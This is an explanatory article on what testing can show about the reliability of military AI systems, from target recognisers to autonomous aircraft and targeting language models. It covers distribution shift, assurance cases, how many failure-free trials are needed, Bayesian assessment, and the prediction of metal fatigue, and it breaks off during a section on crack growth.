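# What testing can establish about safety-critical military AI in combat

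## What is a military AI test, and what is its result evidence for?

Armed forces test and evaluate a weapon before giving it to troops. Testing gathers data on how the weapon behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation judges those data against stated criteria. This practice is old and well organised for aircraft and missiles. The US National Academies study *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that the US Air Force set up its test centre in 1951, partly to reduce the rate of aircraft accidents, and that one wing of the centre now flies more than 1,900 test missions a year.

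Artificial intelligence (AI) puts a different kind of component into these weapons. A programmer writes the procedure that conventional software follows, but in machine learning, the method behind most current AI, developers fit a model with millions or billions of adjustable numbers to a large set of examples, and this fitting produces the procedure. The individual numbers seldom have a plain meaning, so engineers learn how the model behaves mainly by running it and scoring the output. Testing therefore matters a great deal, and even more when the system is safety-critical, meaning that its failure can kill people.

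### Three kinds of system

A target recogniser marks possible targets in images or other sensor data. The best-known American example comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Its computer-vision models label possible targets in live satellite or drone video, and each one appears in a yellow box on screen for a human analyst to check, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS.

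An autonomous vehicle or weapon acts in the physical world without continuous human control. Fortune (2024) reported that software flew the X-62A VISTA, an experimental F-16 fighter, in a practice dogfight in 2024 while the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, sat in the front seat. Newer designs have no cockpit, such as the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, two entrants in the Air Force's programme for drone "wingmen" (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) reserves the term "autonomous weapon" for a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator, so not every autonomous vehicle is an autonomous weapon.

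The third kind is a language model that supports targeting or planning. A language model produces text in answer to requests in ordinary language. One is built into Maven Smart System, the software platform that combines Maven's detections with other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces. Analysts can ask the model about the battlefield and have it propose courses of action. The model was still Anthropic's Claude in the spring of 2026, although the Pentagon had by then told its suppliers to remove Claude from their defence work after a dispute over limits on its use. According to CSIS, US forces used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior US officials who said it helped pick out the most important targets and the weapons to use on them.

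Military AI systems fail in different ways, so testers have to score them differently. A recogniser may mislabel an object, and someone who knows what the object was can mark the error. An autonomous aircraft makes a series of choices, each of which changes the situation it faces next. A language model may produce a plan for a problem that has no single right answer. People also use language models for tasks the models were not specifically trained to do, so testers need to learn which of those tasks a model can do reliably. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats this as an open area of research.

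One kind of AI can also use another's output as its input. A former technology chief for Maven has described language models taking in thousands of detections from computer-vision models and searching them for patterns over time. Any mistakes in those detections then become part of the language models' input. For this reason, the National Academies committee distinguishes an AI element, such as a target detector, from the complete system that contains it, and both from a "joint cognitive system", in which a human and a machine do a job that neither could do alone. A good test score for the element does not show how well the complete system or the joint cognitive system works.

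### Who tests, and who decides

Suppose a contract requires a recogniser to find 90% of the missile launchers in daylight drone video. A developmental test, run under controlled conditions during design, checks whether it does. Engineers call this verification, which means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. In the United States, the contractor runs its own tests, and then Army, Navy and Air Force test centres work with the office buying the system.

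In an operational test, typical users operate the whole system in conditions as realistic as the testers can make them. US law describes it as a field test to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The aim is validation, which means showing that the system does what its users need, regardless of what the contract specified. *Test and Evaluation* (2024), a report by the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's outside advisers on science and technology, describes who was responsible for this testing at the time. Each service had an independent organisation for it, and a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reported to the Secretary of Defense, oversaw them all.

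A system that succeeds at one level of testing may not succeed at another. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored a contest in which a dogfighting program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulation. When the agency moved its dogfighting software into a real aircraft, the test pilots on board kept switching it off. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, writes in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the pilots were reacting to the same manoeuvres that had excited the developers in simulation. The simulated score was a sound measure of how the software performed against an opponent, but the simulation did not test how a pilot on board would react.

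In the traditional Air Force sequence, a system that fails its developmental test goes back to the designers, and one that passes its operational test goes to the troops. Certification is a separate, formal decision by a responsible authority that a system meets a standard or is acceptable for a stated use. The official rules call for several such decisions, such as those on airworthiness, safety and cybersecurity. Testers supply the data for these decisions, but the authority has to judge how strong that evidence is.

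### Reliability and the conditions attached to it

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated time, or on a stated demand, under stated conditions. Engineers measure it over time for equipment that runs continuously, such as a drone's flight-control computer, and per demand for equipment that has to work when called on, such as a missile. A missile that launches correctly 98 times in 100 has a reliability of 0.98 per demand. For a recogniser, each object it processes is a demand, so its errors per hour depend on how often objects appear. A recogniser that mislabels one object in 1,000 will make a mistake about every 100 minutes over a busy road with 600 objects an hour, and about every 17 hours over a quiet one with 60 objects an hour.

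The hazard rate is the rate of failure at a given moment among systems that have survived until then. If it stays constant at λ failures an hour, the reliability over t hours is

R(t) = e^(−λt).

If a drone's control computer has a constant hazard rate of one failure per 1,000 hours, the probability that it gets through a ten-hour flight without failing is e^(−0.01), or about 99%. The hazard rate can also change over time, as it does in a bearing, where it rises as the metal wears. Software does not wear out, but the Department of Defense's AI guidebook says that the errors of machine-learning models are unpredictable in both timing and size, so an average time between failures does not describe them adequately.

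The phrase "under stated conditions" covers a great deal. An operational profile is the mix of conditions and inputs that a system meets in use, with the frequency of each. If a system has accuracy aᵢ in condition i, and that condition makes up a share wᵢ of its work, its overall accuracy is the weighted sum

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ.

An image recogniser that is right 95% of the time in clear air and 50% in dust would score 90.5% on a test with nine-tenths of its images from clear air. A unit that works in dust three days out of five would get 68% from the same model. Real scores can vary as widely. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Military Times, Maven was about 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts, and under 30% accurate in bad conditions. Those figures are too old to describe the present system, but they show that a single accuracy percentage means little without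 the conditions in which it was measured.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. A change in the amount of dust is a mild case, because testers who scored clear and dusty conditions separately can recalculate the average for the new mix. Snow is a harder case if no test image contained any, because testers have no score for snow to include in the average. The National Academies committee considers it certain that fielded models will be used in conditions missing from their training data.

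All these scores depend on knowing the ground truth, meaning what was really there. On a test range, the staff know which vehicles were launchers and which were lorries because they parked them. With archive footage, the ground truth is usually an analyst's label, which may be wrong.

### Claim, evidence and argument

An assurance case is a structured argument that links evidence to a claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The people who write one start with a broad claim, such as "this recogniser is reliable enough for this squadron", and break it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to check against evidence. They also look for "defeaters", the Department of Defense's term for facts that would undermine a claim, and try to answer them.

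Suppose the recogniser found 930 of 1,000 launchers in a set of test images, and its makers claim it will find at least 90% of the launchers the squadron encounters. The score is evidence, but it supports the claim only if several other statements are also true.

| Step in the argument | Evidence for it | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The score is correct | Comparison with ground truth | Analysts mislabelled the images |
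| The test images resemble what the squadron will see | Records of sensor, angle, terrain and weather | The squadron gets a new sensor |
| The squadron has the same model that the testers had | Version records | The maker updates the model |
| Crews act on the output as intended | Trials with ordinary crews | Crews ignore the alerts, or accept them all |

Only the first row is about the test itself. The third may cause the most trouble in wartime, because John Shanahan, the retired general who first headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects AI updates to arrive within hours or days, whereas older military software changed every couple of years. There is also no agreed way to combine the rows. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomy says that overall confidence in an assurance case is hard to assess when parts of it rest on subjective judgement.

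### A recogniser that did well

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a trial of an experimental target-recognition program (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Its accuracy was about 25%, but it estimated its chance of being right at 90%.

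The 90% was a number the program attached to its own answers, although the headline can be read as giving a test score. That number was badly off on the new data, so an operator who used it to decide which detections to trust would have had no warning of the errors. Simpson was describing a test when he gave the 25% figure, not combat, although Military Times later called it a result in "real conditions". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account doesn't show which change made the program perform poorly.

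The program may well have recognised missiles in oblique images as often as its testers reported, and the second result does not show otherwise. The step that failed was the one in the second row of the table, from the test images to other images of the same kind of weapon.

Engineers can often justify inferring an aircraft's performance in untested conditions from test results, because its behaviour mostly changes smoothly with speed and altitude. Good results at two altitudes are therefore evidence about the altitudes between them, and engineers know from physics where to expect exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. No such theory exists for most machine-learning models. A small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, and the Department of Defense's AI guidebook notes that the conditions in which a model performs badly may be scattered among those in which it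 performs well, instead of lying at the edges. It therefore advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately.

Tests of recognisers still have some value. The Defense Science Board judged existing test methods "generally adequate" for a recogniser that looks for major items of military equipment, because neither the equipment nor the sensor changes often and testers have clear measures of success. That judgement seems right when the sensor is stable, but in Simpson's example the sensor changed.

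Even with the same sensor, angle and weather, a good test result can support one claim about performance in the field but not another. A recogniser might flag 90% of launchers and 5% of other vehicles. On a range with 100 launchers and 100 lorries, it would raise 95 flags, of which 90, or about 95%, would be correct. In a region where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the same model with the same error rates would flag 90 of the 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, but also 495 of the 9,900 others, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct. The range result would therefore support the claim that the recogniser finds 90% of launchers in that region, but not the claim that a vehicle it flags there is likely to be a launcher.

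The central question in testing a military AI system is which claims about its performance in combat tests done before combat can support. Asking only whether it passed is of limited use. Suppose a system finds 930 of the 1,000 launchers in a set of test images, a result that takes little more than honest scoring to establish. To claim that it will find nine in ten of the launchers in the next war, evaluators also need an argument that its performance will carry over to places, seasons and sensors they may never have sampled, and to an enemy that wants its launchers to go undetected.

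## How many trials does it take to show that a system is reliable enough?

Even if the trials match combat exactly, with the same places, seasons and sensors, they are only a sample. A missile that fails one launch in ten has a 59% chance of completing five launches without a failure, so five successful launches are weak evidence that a missile fails less often than that.

### Trials without a failure

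Call p the failure rate that the buyer wants to rule out. A system that fails with probability p on each trial will get through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester chooses n so that a system this bad would rarely pass. If C is the confidence the buyer wants, "rarely" means with a probability of 1 − C, so

(1 − p)^n = 1 − C,

and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p),

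which the tester rounds up to a whole number of trials.

| Failure rate to exclude | Trials at 95% confidence, no failures | Trials at 99% confidence, no failures | Trials at 95% confidence, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |

For small p, the formula gives roughly 3/p trials at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the same multipliers for software that runs continuously, with hours in place of trials. To exclude a rate of one failure per 100 million hours at 95% confidence, a system has to run for 300 million hours without failing.

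Here, 95% confidence means that a system with a true failure rate of p or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of being good enough, because that probability also depends on how likely the system was to be good enough before testing.

The formula limits the buyer's risk of accepting an unreliable missile, but not the maker's risk of having a reliable one rejected. If the requirement allows one failure in ten launches, a missile that fails only one in 100 still has about a 25% chance of failing at least once in 29 launches. A buyer who insists on no failures will therefore reject about a quarter of designs that good. A longer test that allows some failures would reject fewer of them.

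### When a trial fails

If the plan allows one failure, the tester has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 1 − C.

The last column of the table gives the results. One failure raises the number of trials needed by nearly 60%, to 46, and a second raises it to 61.

The tester has to choose the plan in advance. Suppose a team plans to require 29 launches without a failure, sees one failure, and decides to extend the test to 46 launches with one failure allowed. For a missile that really fails one launch in ten, this raises the chance of passing from under 5% to about 7%. Repeated extensions would raise it further.

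When a trial reveals a fault, engineers usually repair it, and it is then unclear how much evidence the earlier trials still provide. Littlewood (2000) says in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the cautious policy is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the trials since the repair. If a missile failed on its 28th launch and was then repaired, none of those 28 launches would count.

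### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation faced this problem with digital flight control long before it did with machine learning. In 1993 the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can show that such software is as reliable as it needs to be. The usual target was a failure probability between 10^−7 and 10^−9 for a flight of one to ten hours.

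In Butler and Finelli's model, a program contains its faults from the start, and chance comes in through the surroundings, which supply inputs in an unpredictable order. If the program fails on each input with probability p and handles K inputs an hour, the probability that it fails at least once in t hours is

P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt).

This is the formula for a constant hazard rate, with λ = Kp. A flight-control program handles about ten inputs a second. For its chance of failure in a ten-hour flight to be at most 10^−9, p must be at most about 2.8 × 10^−15.

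Engineers traditionally check such a figure with a life test, in which they run several identical units and wait for failures. A failure probability of 10^−9 in ten hours corresponds to an average of about 10^10 hours between failures. Butler and Finelli calculated how long such a test would take, on average, to produce one failure.

| Units on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
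| 1 | 10^10 hours, or about 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 10^9 hours, or about 114,000 years |
| 100 | 10^8 hours, or about 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 10^6 hours, or about 114 years |

A single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate, so a useful test would take longer still.

Testers can run some systems much faster than they run in use. If the real system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can reach the same target in 16 days. Recognisers may also suit this approach, since a computer can process stored images much faster than a drone can collect them. But someone also has to establish whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than running the program.

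The problem also arises at failure rates higher than one in a billion. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

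That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles without an injury would show that the cars match human drivers on injuries. An army could likewise learn fairly soon how often an autonomous lorry leaves the track, but still know very little about how often it will kill someone.

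### Learning from repairs

Developers find and repair many faults before they have a final version, and ignoring the record of those failures seems wasteful. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the times between successive failures and extrapolate it to estimate how reliable the final version is.

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to estimate how much testing a program would need to reach the flight-control target. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. The logarithms of these probabilities fitted a straight line well, with each repair cutting the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 10^14 test inputs, or 340,000 years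 at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

Littlewood describes the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures early, leaving many that cause failures only rarely. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of running.

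His more serious objection, which applies even when the reliability target is modest, is that a repair can introduce a new fault, and nothing in the earlier record limits how bad that fault might be. This problem looks worse for an image recogniser than for ordinary software, because retraining can change its answers on images it used to get right.

Growth models are still useful for planning. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted them to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's self-driving cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) recommends this use but argues against basing safety decisions on the models' forecasts.

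### Adding more versions

Another way round the numbers is to build a very reliable system out of moderately reliable parts. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system goes wrong only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the system fails with probability

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p².

If p is one in a million, this is about 3 × 10^−12 per input. At one input a second, the system would have about a 10^−8 chance of failing in an hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, that chance could be as high as 10^−2.

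Independence is a reasonable assumption for hardware faults in processors in separate boxes with separate power supplies. It did not hold for software in the best-known experiment, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, as Littlewood explains, and some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version makes a failure by another more likely. For example, two recognisers that use the same camera will both perform worse when dust covers a launcher.

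Engineers cannot easily determine by testing how often versions fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. They could test for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would estimate the system's failure rate at about 3 × 10^−10 an hour, but the true rate would be more than 300 times higher.

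The experiments agree that redundancy improves reliability, but engineers can't tell by how much in a particular case. Littlewood is more hopeful about backing up a complex system with one so simple that it may have no design faults. If the complex system fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a one in 100 chance that the backup's design is flawed, then the chance that both fail on a demand is at most about one in a million. Multiplying the two probabilities is easier to defend here because it treats the main system's failures as independent of whether the backup has a design flaw, rather than of whether the backup fails on a particular input.

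### What prior evidence buys

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also published an analysis of these limits in 1993, using Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, called a prior, and revises it as results come in. As Littlewood later summarised their result, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another t₀ hours. One way to see this is to give every failure rate equal weight at the start. The probability of surviving another t hours is then

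t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A drone's control computer that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 99% chance of completing its next ten-hour flight without one. The chance of failure on that flight would fall to one in a billion only after about 10^10 hours without failure, which matches Butler and Finelli's figure.

An assessor with good evidence about the design can begin with more confidence in the system. But few people can honestly assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and when a test produces no failures, those guesses largely determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a limited statement, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at or below some engineering goal. The assessor then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the lowest final confidence.

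For a test without failures, the worst prior has all its weight at two points. A share θ, the assessor's initial confidence, lies at the goal ε. The rest lies just above p, the rate to be excluded, because a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one when it is only just bad. After n clean trials, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

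Zhao and colleagues (2020) applied this to Kalra and Paddock's cars, with a goal of 100 times fewer deaths than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million in the RAND calculation. An assessor who starts out only 10% sure needs 476 million. For a missile with a goal of one failure in 1,000 and a requirement of one in 100, the formula gives 83 launches for an assessor who starts out 90% sure and 569 for one who starts out 10% sure, compared with 299 in the classical calculation.

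A strong prior does reduce the amount of testing needed, but the assessor who held one was already 90% confident and used the test to reach 95%. Most of the confidence came from the evidence behind the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simulation, the record of similar systems, and verification of simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning. Developers of a recogniser with no such subsystem have much less evidence to draw on, because they cannot prove that its design is correct.

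Conservative inference also requires much more evidence when failures have occurred. In one example, self-driving cars have caused 43 deaths, and the claim is that their death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. To support this claim, the assessor with the strong prior needs 79 billion miles of driving, compared with 5 billion under the RAND method.

The type of failure also affects how much testing is needed. A recogniser can miss a launcher or mistake a lorry for one, and a log that records only "error" does not distinguish the two. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a safety monitor in a self-driving car that makes its first mistake after about 9 × 10^11 correct decisions. To regain the confidence lost through that mistake, an assessor who takes its type into account needs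 about 10^13 more correct decisions, roughly 1,000 times as many as one who ignores it. With weaker prior evidence, no amount of further testing is enough, because the assessor cannot rule out that good monitors practically never make this kind of mistake. In that case, a single one is overwhelming evidence against the monitor.

### Modest requirements

Most weapons do not have to be as reliable as an airliner. Many military requirements set a reliability between 0.9 and 0.99 per demand, which can be tested with 29 to 299 trials without a failure. For the recogniser that found 930 of 1,000 launchers, the miss rate is at most about 8.5% at 95% confidence, so sampling error does not undermine the claim that it finds 90%.

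Engineers have tested civilian systems against stricter targets than these. The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Showing this at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, and Littlewood reports that testers ran a test of that size. But the tests did not reflect the real mix of demands, so they could not support the figure directly. Experts weighed them alongside other evidence and settled on one in 1,000, which a review of the plant's wider safety case found sufficient.

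In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Rob Ashmore of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argues that defence engineers should quantify software reliability more often. If they treat software as practically infallible in a risk calculation, they may spend their effort improving the wrong parts. His team used an automated test set-up on a control algorithm already in service, running 320 tests a second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and at that speed a 32-core computer could try them all within a day, leaving no sampling error. When there are too many inputs to try them all, 4.61 million tests without a failure would exclude a failure rate of one in a million at 99% confidence. Ashmore considers this practical for much small embedded software.

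This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can quantify software reliability, but it only partly applies to AI. A greyscale image of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 8 bits for each, has 2^80,000 possible values, so a recogniser cannot be tested exhaustively. Millions of random tests would be feasible if someone could supply millions of realistic images with correct labels. Ashmore himself doubts that the millions of hours needed to test real-time software are plausible.

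Even a modest reliability requirement takes many trials if the system must meet it separately in each condition. Three sensors, four kinds of weather and five kinds of terrain make 60 combinations, so requiring 29 trials without a failure in each means 1,740 trials in total. Testers could easily run that many trials on stored images, but they could not fire that many missiles.

A weapon may have a modest requirement for success but a strict one for safety. An army might accept a weapon that misses one target in ten, but not one that attacks one in ten of the friendly vehicles it encounters. If the limit for friendly vehicles were one in 100,000, testers would need to present the weapon with about 300,000 of them and see it attack none.

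### What every figure assumes

All these numbers depend on four assumptions: the trials are independent, the system stays the same, the trials are random draws from the real operational profile, and someone scores every trial correctly.

Three hundred frames of drone video count as far fewer than 300 independent trials if most of them show the same lorry under the same tree. A standard correction from survey sampling divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same cluster. With a correlation of 0.5, ten passes of 30 frames each are equivalent to about 19 independent trials, which is too few to exclude a failure rate as high as one in ten.

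When an assessor doubts that test results are independent, a longer run of tests without failures can eventually lower confidence in the system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is initially 75% confident that some software fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, and who wants to show that it fails on no more than one in 10,000. As tests without failures accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence first rises and then falls, because a very long run without failures starts to suggest that the test cases are too easy or that the scoring misses failures. In some cases, a few failures would leave the assessor more confident than none. Confidence does not fall in this way if the software has a real chance of being free of faults, but Salako and Zhao do not expect software that relies on machine learning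 to have such a chance.

Updates break the assumption that the system is fixed, and they are a particular problem with language models. Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculate how many more clean miles a car needs if it is updated after covering its first 69 million. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million, while one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million. The second figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the strong prior applied only to the old version.

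The operational profile is hard to reproduce even before an enemy tries to change it. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that inputs in the test record must have the same distribution as inputs in future use, not just a similar one. They describe a developer who told assessors that a piece of software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. Trials with the signal present would not have revealed this dependence, however many were run.

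Scoring is hardest when the system's own action removes the evidence. Salako and Muhammad note that if a safety monitor stops a vehicle and no accident follows, the outcome does not show that stopping was necessary, so testers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Scorers can also overlook failures. If they miss half of them, 299 apparently clean trials rule out a failure rate of 2% rather than 1%.

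## How do engineers predict when a part will fail from fatigue?

Engineers can predict some failures from far fewer trials than the zero-failure formula requires, because they know the physical causes. Metal fatigue is the classic example. The National Academies' *Current Research in Reliability Modeling and Inference*, which came out of a workshop on defence systems in the early 2000s, described fatigue as probably the leading cause of hardware failure in the field.

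### From repeated loads to fracture

Engineers call it overstress when a single load exceeds a part's strength and breaks it. In fatigue, loads well below that strength break the part because they recur thousands or millions of times. A wing, for example, bends upwards on every flight and relaxes after every landing, and gusts add smaller cycles in between.

The damage usually starts where stress is concentrated, such as at a scratch, a groove or the edge of a bolt hole. Repeated loading opens a tiny crack there, and each further cycle lengthens it slightly. As the crack grows, the remaining metal carries the same load over a smaller area, and eventually the part breaks under an ordinary load.

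To measure how long a material lasts, engineers put identical specimens in a machine, load each one up and down between fixed limits until it breaks, and count the cycles. Plotting the stress S against the number of cycles to failure N gives the S-N curve. A common formula for it, which Farid (2021), in *Data-driven method for real-time prediction and uncertainty quantification of fatigue failure*, also uses, is

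N = (S/A)^(1/b),

where A and b are constants of the material and b is negative. This version applies when the load swings equally in both directions, and a steady pull on top of the swings shortens the life. If b is −0.1, raising the stress by 10% cuts the life by about 61%. Many steels also have an endurance limit, a stress below which repeated loading does practically no damage.

Fatigue tests can be quick. A machine running at 50 cycles a second applies a million cycles in under six hours, so engineers can watch specimens fail in the laboratory long before any aircraft has flown that many cycles.

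### Adding up the damage

Parts in service undergo many different stresses. Engineers describe these with a load spectrum, a record or forecast of how often the part is stressed at each level. Real loads rise and fall irregularly, so engineers first break the record into separate cycles of known size, using a procedure called rainflow counting.

Miner's rule then adds up the damage. If a part goes through nᵢ cycles at a stress that would break it after Nᵢ cycles, it uses up a fraction nᵢ/Nᵢ of its life. The total damage is

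D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + … + nₖ/Nₖ,

and engineers expect failure when D is near 1.

Take an invented part that survives 1,000,000 cycles at low stress, 100,000 at medium stress and 10,000 at high stress.

| Stress | Cycles to failure | Cycles in a peacetime year | Life used | Cycles in a combat year | Life used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 0.050 | 50,000 | 0.050 |
| Medium | 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.020 | 10,000 | 0.100 |
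| High | 10,000 | 50 | 0.005 | 500 | 0.050 |
| Total | | 52,050 | 0.075 | 60,500 | 0.200 |

The part should last about 13 years (1/0.075) in peacetime but only five in combat. A combat year has only 16% more cycles but does more than two and a half times the damage, because the extra cycles are the harsher ones. An air force that counted only cycles or flying hours would miss most of the added damage.

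The rule also applies when a part's use changes partway through its life. After six years in peacetime, the part has used 0.45 of its life, which leaves enough for 2.75 years of combat.

Arvid Palmgren proposed this sum in 1924, and Miner later put it in its classic form. Fatigue became an urgent subject after the Comet, an early jet airliner, broke up in flight, and by the mid-1960s engineers had published about two dozen rules for predicting it. Sam Saunders, who had worked on the problem at Boeing, told the National Academies workshop that none of them was very successful, but that Miner's rule was the most accurate on average.

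### Scatter and small samples

An accurate prediction of average life is not enough to keep a pilot safe, because parts that seem identical last for different times. If the median life is 13 years, half of the parts will break sooner.

Birnbaum and Saunders worked out a distribution for these lifetimes from a simple picture of damage. Each period of use adds a random amount of damage, and the part fails when the total reaches a threshold ω. After many periods, the total damage at time t is approximately normal, with mean μt and variance σ²t. The probability that the part has failed by time t is then

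F(t) = Φ[(μt − ω)/(σ√t)] = Φ[(√(t/β) − √(β/t))/α],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, β = ω/μ is the median life and α = σ/√(μω) measures the scatter.

Suppose the invented part has a median life of 13.3 years in peacetime and α is 0.3. One part in 1,000 will have failed after about 5.4 years, and one in a million after about 3.5 years. Engineers therefore divide the typical life by a scatter factor to get a safe life. Here the factor would be about 2.5 for a risk of one in 1,000 and 3.8 for one in a million.

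Engineers can also make the allowance by assuming that the part is weaker. Dekker (2018), in *Reliability modelling for fatigue life prediction*, gives an S-N curve for a helicopter part that lies far enough below the test results that, with 95% confidence, all but one part in a million should be stronger. A small reduction in assumed strength greatly shortens the predicted life. With b at −0.1, a 20% reduction cuts it to about a tenth.

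Engineers support a figure of one in a million for a helicopter part by testing a handful of parts, rather than three million, then assuming the shape of the distribution and extrapolating into its tail. This is the weakest step in the statistics. Francisco Samaniego showed the National Academies workshop an example using simulated failure times. Four standard distributions all seemed to fit when he used 20 failure times, but all four fitted badly when he used 100.

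The same problem occurs with real specimens. *Parametric Probabilistic Approach for Cumulative Fatigue Damage Using Double Linear Damage Rule* (Dias, Ekwaro-Osire and colleagues, 2024) examined tests in which earlier researchers had broken 200 specimens of a nickel-silver alloy at each of two stresses. Estimates of the scatter stabilized only after about 150 to 180 specimens. When Dias and colleagues drew 20 at random and estimated the distribution without assuming its shape, the result was unreliable. A more cautious method that used only the mean and spread of the 20 did much better, but agreement over the bulk of the lifetimes is weak evidence about the one part in a million. Dekker's remedy is to use data on scatter from tests on other components, which helps if those components vary in the same way.

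Small specimens also lack the joints and fasteners of a real structure. In a full-scale test, engineers mount a complete component or airframe in a rig and use hydraulic jacks to load it through thousands of simulated flights. To approve a life of 6,000 hours with a scatter factor of 2.5, they would have to simulate 15,000 hours without a failure. Such tests can reveal a weak joint that nobody had thought to analyse. But they are expensive, so engineers rarely run enough of them to measure the scatter directly.

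### Retiring parts and inspecting them

The simplest way to use a predicted life is to throw the part away when it reaches that limit. Ted Nicholas told the workshop that the US Air Force set such limits for engine parts using a cautious lower bound on life. The policy was costly because many of the discarded parts could have lasted several times longer.

The alternative, damage tolerance, allows for cracks and relies on finding them in time. Engineers need to know how fast a crack grows, and they often use Paris's law:

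da/dN = C(ΔK)^m.

Here a is the crack's length, N is the number of cycles, and C and m are constants that engineers measure by growing cracks in specimens. ΔK describes how much the stress around the crack tip varies in each cycle. It is proportional to the applied stress range and to the square root of the crack's length, so a longer crack grows faster.

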